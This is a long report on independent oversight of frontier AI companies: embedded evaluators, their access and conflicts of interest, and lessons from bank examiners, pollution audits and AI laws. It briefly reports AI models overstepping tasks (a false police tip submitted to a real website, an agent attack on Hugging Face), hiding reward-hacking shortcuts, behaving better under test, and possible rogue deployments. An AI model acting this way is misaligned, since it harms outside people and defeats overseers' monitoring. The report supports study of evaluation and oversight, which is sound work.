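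The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the incident. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. A classifier that looks for escapes might well have missed this incident, because Haiku's task already involved using public webpages. Haiku needed a check on what it was about to submit, or a rule against submitting anything to a real site.

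In both companies' incidents, models kept going when they should have stopped, and the developers had weaker safeguards on internal work than on public products. Sometimes the last safeguard was an outsider, such as Hugging Face or the software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's incident that same month.

The companies' oversight failed at different points. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the break-in and either misread them or did not pass them on, so the company most needed a better process for turning alerts into decisions. Anthropic appears to have had no timely warning of the false police tip, though a single transcript would have revealed it if anyone had read it. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to piece together the work of hundreds of agents, and a reviewer who read only one transcript could have missed most of what was happening.

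## How independent are the outside assessors working inside AI companies?

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. METR published a summary of one such test, of GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026. Even a perfect test of Sol would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face in July, and could not have shown that OpenAI was running some evaluations without its usual monitors.

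Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, makes this case in general terms in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies use models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

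Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine training itself, including saved versions of the model from different stages, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. In Google's run with the misplaced penalty, only a comparison with the start of training showed that the model was hiding more of its shortcuts.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies announced their first arrangements that autumn:

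| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Six people with access like that of employees | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
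| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Own findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, on released models only |
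| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal signals during training | Researchers who work alongside OpenAI's staff | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

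OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the evaluators "assessors" and describes an agreed scope for each. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

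Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment but did accept free tokens, the units by which companies charge for the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

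The companies also mostly decide how long the access lasts. Apollo's pilot ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating the next assessment. Amodei described Anthropic's commitment as "ongoing", but Gyges argues that Anthropic could remove METR at any time.

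### What METR has been able to report

METR has worked with these companies for longest, so its record is the best test of what an evaluator can achieve on such terms.

In October 2025, METR assessed Anthropic's case that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage. METR saw both the full and public versions of the report, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance, and agreed that the risk was low. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. Private criticism therefore improved the report, but the public saw a shorter list of faults than METR had originally found.

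METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

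The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Suppose ten companies join such a project and three have serious weaknesses. If two of those three withdraw, the report will show one weak company in eight, and readers won't know that the original figure was three in ten. METR's report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether any others joined and then withdrew.

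The option to leave can also influence a report when nobody uses it. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a point in its favour, but readers can't check which claims it left out.

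METR has nevertheless contradicted its hosts in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research and judged that the account did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. METR also sent testers to look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and publicly reported that they had found some at each company.

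### The redacted evidence

The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. This matters for oversight generally because people may have less time to notice and correct a problem if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near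 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could state these main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing one company's methods could make the danger worse. But the same information is also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have had a reason to withhold it even if it posed no danger.

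METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR exercised this right at the start of its report and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR relied on more than this index, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts would be most useful with that sort of evidence, since they might interpret it differently.

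At least the redactions did not hide an unwelcome conclusion. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

METR's access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than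 two". Both versions were defensible, but only someone who had seen the private one could point out how close the estimate was to two.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Congress could then check METR's reasoning without Anthropic revealing its methods to competitors.

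### The evaluators' own conditions

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Some of the signatories therefore have an interest in how well the arrangements meet these conditions.

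The letter first calls for evaluators to be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control. METR and Transluce come close to meeting these conditions, except for the redactions and the free tokens. Accenture does not, because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. If OpenAI is paying Goodfire as a contractor, as Mowshowitz suspects, that arrangement probably wouldn't meet the conditions either.

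Companies should also admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. OpenAI chose four organisations and Anthropic three, with METR working at both. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold is a good example of what the signatories want.

The letter accepts redactions only if they protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy or public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions fits that list, although the signatories probably did not have in mind removing most of the best evidence. OpenAI's terms for Transluce are harder to reconcile with the letter, because Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about such models. The risk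 from unreleased models was one of the main reasons for moving evaluators inside companies. The full report will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. This partly meets the letter's demand that evaluators be able to speak to a company's board without going through its managers.

The fourth condition is that evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are protected from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding. METR's funding looks secure against pressure from any one company, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But a company can also punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, and METR's remarks about working relationships suggest that evaluators take this possibility seriously.

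Finally, evaluators should have the same access as senior company staff who do comparable work, including frank one-to-one conversations with employees. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest. OpenAI's evaluators say their access falls well short of this. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). With so little access, Apollo may be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

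NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks it may satisfy a weaker pledge that OpenAI made in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

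Apollo went ahead with a pilot it considered inadequate, after insisting on the right to explain its working conditions publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will likewise describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard set of terms published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Neither safeguard gives an evaluator more evidence, but if Apollo reports that it found no sign of covert misbehaviour, readers will know how little of the training it could examine.

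### Shared funders and staff

Evaluators can meet all five conditions and still have a lot in common with the people they evaluate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the connections among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. He asks whether people would trust the evaluators of oil companies if the companies' investors also funded them.

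Gyges makes a similar argument about METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the research centre that METR grew out of. METR has mostly ended that connection, Gyges writes, but it recently received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

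The evaluators do have safeguards. METR refuses cash from AI companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, staff should consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the full details of a potential conflict were published. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, and refuses work that would misrepresent its findings. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to add that many former AI company employees have sold their shares, and that some of the billionaires have given their stakes to charity. He replies that the problem is structural, whatever the individuals intend, and that public trust depends on whether evaluators appear independent as well as on how they behave.

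These links don't prove that METR has softened a finding, and its public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it can reach unwelcome ones. Funders who fear a catastrophe also have a reason to want strict evaluators. The links may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask than on what they find. People with similar training and worries may all look for AI systems that escape human control, and pay less attention to discrimination or fraud. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", would presumably set different priorities.

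Ties between evaluators also affect how much a company gains by admitting several of them. One of METR's board members, for example, used to advise Transluce. If evaluators share funders, former colleagues and assumptions, they may overlook the same fault, as AI judges from different companies often do. Nobody has measured this for evaluators. To reduce the risk, a company could admit people with different backgrounds and views, such as bank auditors, accident investigators or academics who doubt the importance of catastrophic risk.

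### Whether employees can speak to evaluators

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff. Records may show that an alert went off, but often only the people on duty can explain why they ignored it. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Such questions are useful only if employees believe they can speak safely.

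On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper on monitoring written reasoning. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job, but that OpenAI objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

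Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the case as a warning against self-regulation. He works with whistleblowers at AI companies, so he starts from a definite point of view. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because a company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator and still object to something the employee discloses. To settle the matter, one would need to see the messages and the policy that applied to them. Meanwhile, a cautious employee who doesn't know whom to believe has good reason to say less to METR.

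OpenAI and METR continued to work together. METR published the results of its test of OpenAI's monitors on 22 October, and OpenAI included METR in its November programme. But that programme limits what evaluators can do with employees' information. Apollo can publish something it learned in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered the team to ignore an alert. Apollo can report the order if it was in writing and Apollo has access to it. If the manager gave the order aloud, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and asking for it might reveal who talked. This requirement protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that is hardest to find any other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain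 how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and Anthropic has repeated the comparison. At the largest American banks, these supervisors work on site year-round. Like METR's staff, they see internal records and talk to employees, and they can follow a problem as it develops.

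Embedded evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners. A bank can't choose its government examiners or dismiss them. Examiners can demand its records, and deliberately obstructing them is a crime. Regulators can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it, or remove its executives. If METR found that Anthropic was about to start a dangerous training run, it could warn the staff and publish its conclusions, but it could not stop the run. In the oversight loop, embedded evaluators can observe and judge, but they have to persuade someone else to intervene.

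Gyges thinks the comparison is so misleading that it could weaken real regulation, by making a voluntary arrangement look official. He also thinks METR is far too small for the job, with about 35 employees compared with thousands at Anthropic. Size is the easier problem, since METR has money to hire more people, but hiring would not give it the power to compel Anthropic to do anything.

The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can publish findings. American law keeps examiners' reports confidential, so depositors don't normally learn that a regulator has found their bank badly run. METR, by contrast, told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. Publication can lead customers, investors and Congress to put pressure on a company, although this works slowly and depends on people paying attention.

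The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators, gets nearly all its money from fees that banks pay. The fees are compulsory, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. METR takes no fees from Anthropic but needs the company's permission to enter the building, which may give Anthropic more influence over METR than a compulsory fee would.

Legal powers help only if examiners use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found.

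## Does compulsory auditing produce honest assessments?

The weakest point of the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is that the company can refuse evaluators. A law could remove that power, but auditors may still have reasons to please the company.

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), proposed compulsory audits for AI systems on which people's safety depends, such as those in hospitals, vehicles and financial trading. The 20 authors include a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. They were dissatisfied with statements of ethical principles. A survey had found 84 sets of these, 73 of which mentioned transparency, but such principles give engineers little practical help. Auditors would instead check three things:

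- whether the developer assessed the risks before putting the system into use
- whether the system keeps an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder
- whether it follows the rules of the place and industry where it operates.

Compliance with each rule would be a yes-or-no question. An oversight board for each industry would settle doubtful cases, and insurers could use the results to set premiums.

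Falco and colleagues model their proposal on financial auditing, which they think has earned public trust, apart from cases of fraud such as Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Arthur Andersen could have lost both by upsetting Enron. The same conflict of interest can arise in most audit markets, because companies choose and pay their own auditors.

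### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions during three visits a year. The plants hired and paid the auditors, though the state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

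Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year trial on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
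| Repeat measurements | None that affected auditors | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. If an auditor falsified reports at ten plants, and each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

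Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from selecting more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits, and the reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from accurate readings, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and in practice kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

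The trial introduced all its changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. If only the fee rose, a plant could still outbid it with a side payment. Repeat measurements do little if leniency still helps an auditor get rehired, as does random assignment if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries.

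### From factories to AI companies

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. Gujarat's plants also chose their own auditors under the usual system. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them, much as the central pool did in the trial. Nothing about AI prevents a public body from assigning evaluators to companies, paying the evaluators a fixed fee and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

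Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, even in the trial, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. AI models can similarly behave better when they detect a test. Preparing is harder when evaluators sample records of ordinary use without saying beforehand which ones they will choose.

The repeat measurements are much harder to copy in AI auditing. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large, consistent gap between the two sets of readings suggested false reporting. AI evaluators have no agreed measurement of this kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors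 keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Results also depend on the tools, memory and budget that testers give a model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares testing a model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. Two honest teams could therefore reach different answers if they set up the same model differently. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, it might reward them for following the consensus.

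One way to test evaluators is to create a case where the regulator already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did something similar when they trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. A regulator could use such exercises to compare evaluators, although an evaluator that finds a planted fault might still miss a new kind.

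There are also far fewer auditors for AI. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms audited plants in the sample, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Several of these organisations share funders and former colleagues, and random assignment achieves less when the candidates are alike.

Companies can also influence evaluators without paying for the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard terms do not screen for pending job offers and cannot stop the prospect of future access from shaping a report. He imagines a company offering an evaluator four times their salary in the middle of an assessment. Having a public body assign evaluators would address the worry about future access. To address job offers, the law would also have to stop evaluators from joining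 a company soon after assessing it.

### Hiring tools in New York City

In 2021, New York City passed one of the first laws to require audits of AI, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The law has no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.2 complies as long as it publishes the number.

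Few employers have published audit reports or the notices to candidates that the law requires. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted a report.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tool, and they don't have to tell anyone. An employer that expects an embarrassing result can avoid the audit by having managers give the score slightly less weight, so the few published results may come disproportionately from employers that expected good ones.

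Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, concludes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Choosing auditors at random would not have helped with tools that nobody had submitted for audit.

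### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by having the European Commission designate which companies must be audited. These are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it related services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

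The first reports appeared in November 2024, many of them by the largest accounting firms. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. The explanation goes to the Commission, which can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

These audits produced far more public information than New York's. They also ran into the measurement problem, because an auditor can check whether a platform publishes a list of its advertisements but has no standard test for whether the platform has properly reduced risks to public debate. In some of the first audits, platforms themselves defined the Act's vaguer terms.

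In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, for faults including misleading blue ticks and an inadequate record of advertisements. The case came from the Commission's own investigation, which began almost a year before any audit report was public. So far, the audits seem more useful for giving a regulator evidence than for replacing the regulator.

### Rules for frontier AI in December 2026

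Governments have done less about the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier models. No measure in force in early December 2026 makes a company accept a frontier-model assessor whom somebody else has chosen as part of a routine audit:

| Measure | Status | Who chooses and pays the assessor | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025, for companies that sign it | The company | The European Commission |
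| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company, if it uses one | The company, while the state can fine it for breaking its own published safety rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | The company, if it uses one | The company, while the state can fine it for breaches of the Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary since 29 September 2026 | The company | A committee of the company's board |

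The EU code goes furthest, expecting signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The second exception matters because evaluators are scarce, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding unsustainable. The AI Act, the code's legal basis, comes closest in current law to providing an examiner the company cannot choose, because it lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

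California and New York rely on disclosure and do not require audits. Their laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents. Companies must keep any published promise to use outside assessors, which gives cautious ones a reason to promise little.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a White House accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's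 safeguards and then certify them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from formal standards, but her objection is sound.

Legislators have proposed stronger measures. In June 2026, a draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft also had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, which would help auditors who rely on staff to speak frankly.

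In July, a bipartisan group drew a narrower bill from it, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI supports it. The bill was still a proposal in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) said it would embed outside evaluators in AI companies.

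Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act lacks truly independent verification and does not ensure that companies keep records as events happen, so oversight would begin too late. The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about records, because investigators relied on the agents' transcripts to reconstruct it.

California may act before Congress does. In June, two legislators said they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to set joint standards for outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the governor wanted action within 30 days on AI safety proposals that would require outside oversight of large developers and let the state shut systems down in an emergency.

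### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a much more forceful federal law. AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

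The plan would give officials the power to intervene, which METR lacks at Anthropic. If an evaluator found a serious problem during the waiting period, officials could act before the model had shaped its successor. But METR's October assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so evaluators would need people and methods ready in advance.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the industry it is meant to restrain. The criticism is strongest on cost. If a hypothetical audit cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. The Center for Democracy and Technology has similar worries about "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals, according to Broadband Breakfast.

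Exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to do, answers much of this objection. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would also have little reason to ask for a law that let officials stop its own training. It would have more reason to influence who writes the tests, so an appointing body without ties to the companies would be a better safeguard than abandoning the audits.

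### Who should do the checking?

Most proposals assign auditing to licensed private firms, government staff or evaluators whom companies must let in. Fathom supports using licensed firms. In the model it describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify them, and companies volunteer for verification in return for public trust and "legal clarity".

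Competition among verifiers could bring in expertise that a government would struggle to hire, but it could also reward leniency. Suppose a model has a serious fault that each of five verifiers has an 80% chance of finding. A single assigned verifier would miss it 20% of the time. If the company could quietly try all five and publish only a favourable report, and the verifiers' mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would miss the fault would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

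Fathom, a supporter, praises a framework that combines licensing with pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Licensing would probably not be enough, since Gujarat already certified its auditors and could strike them off. Pooled funding is more promising, especially if a public body assigns the verifier and every completed audit goes on record. Companies could then no longer choose their verifier, so the arrangement would be much less of a market.

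An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. If a lenient verifier could grant that protection, people harmed by a faulty system might be worse off than with no audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

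Government examiners don't compete for clients. In its critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. But it notes that the government evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block a release, so a company could go ahead despite its objections.

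Officials also face political pressure, and the public may not be able to see what they do. The Center for American Progress (2026) reports that in August the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models but declined to publish it. Outsiders can't tell whether examiners apply an unpublished framework strictly.

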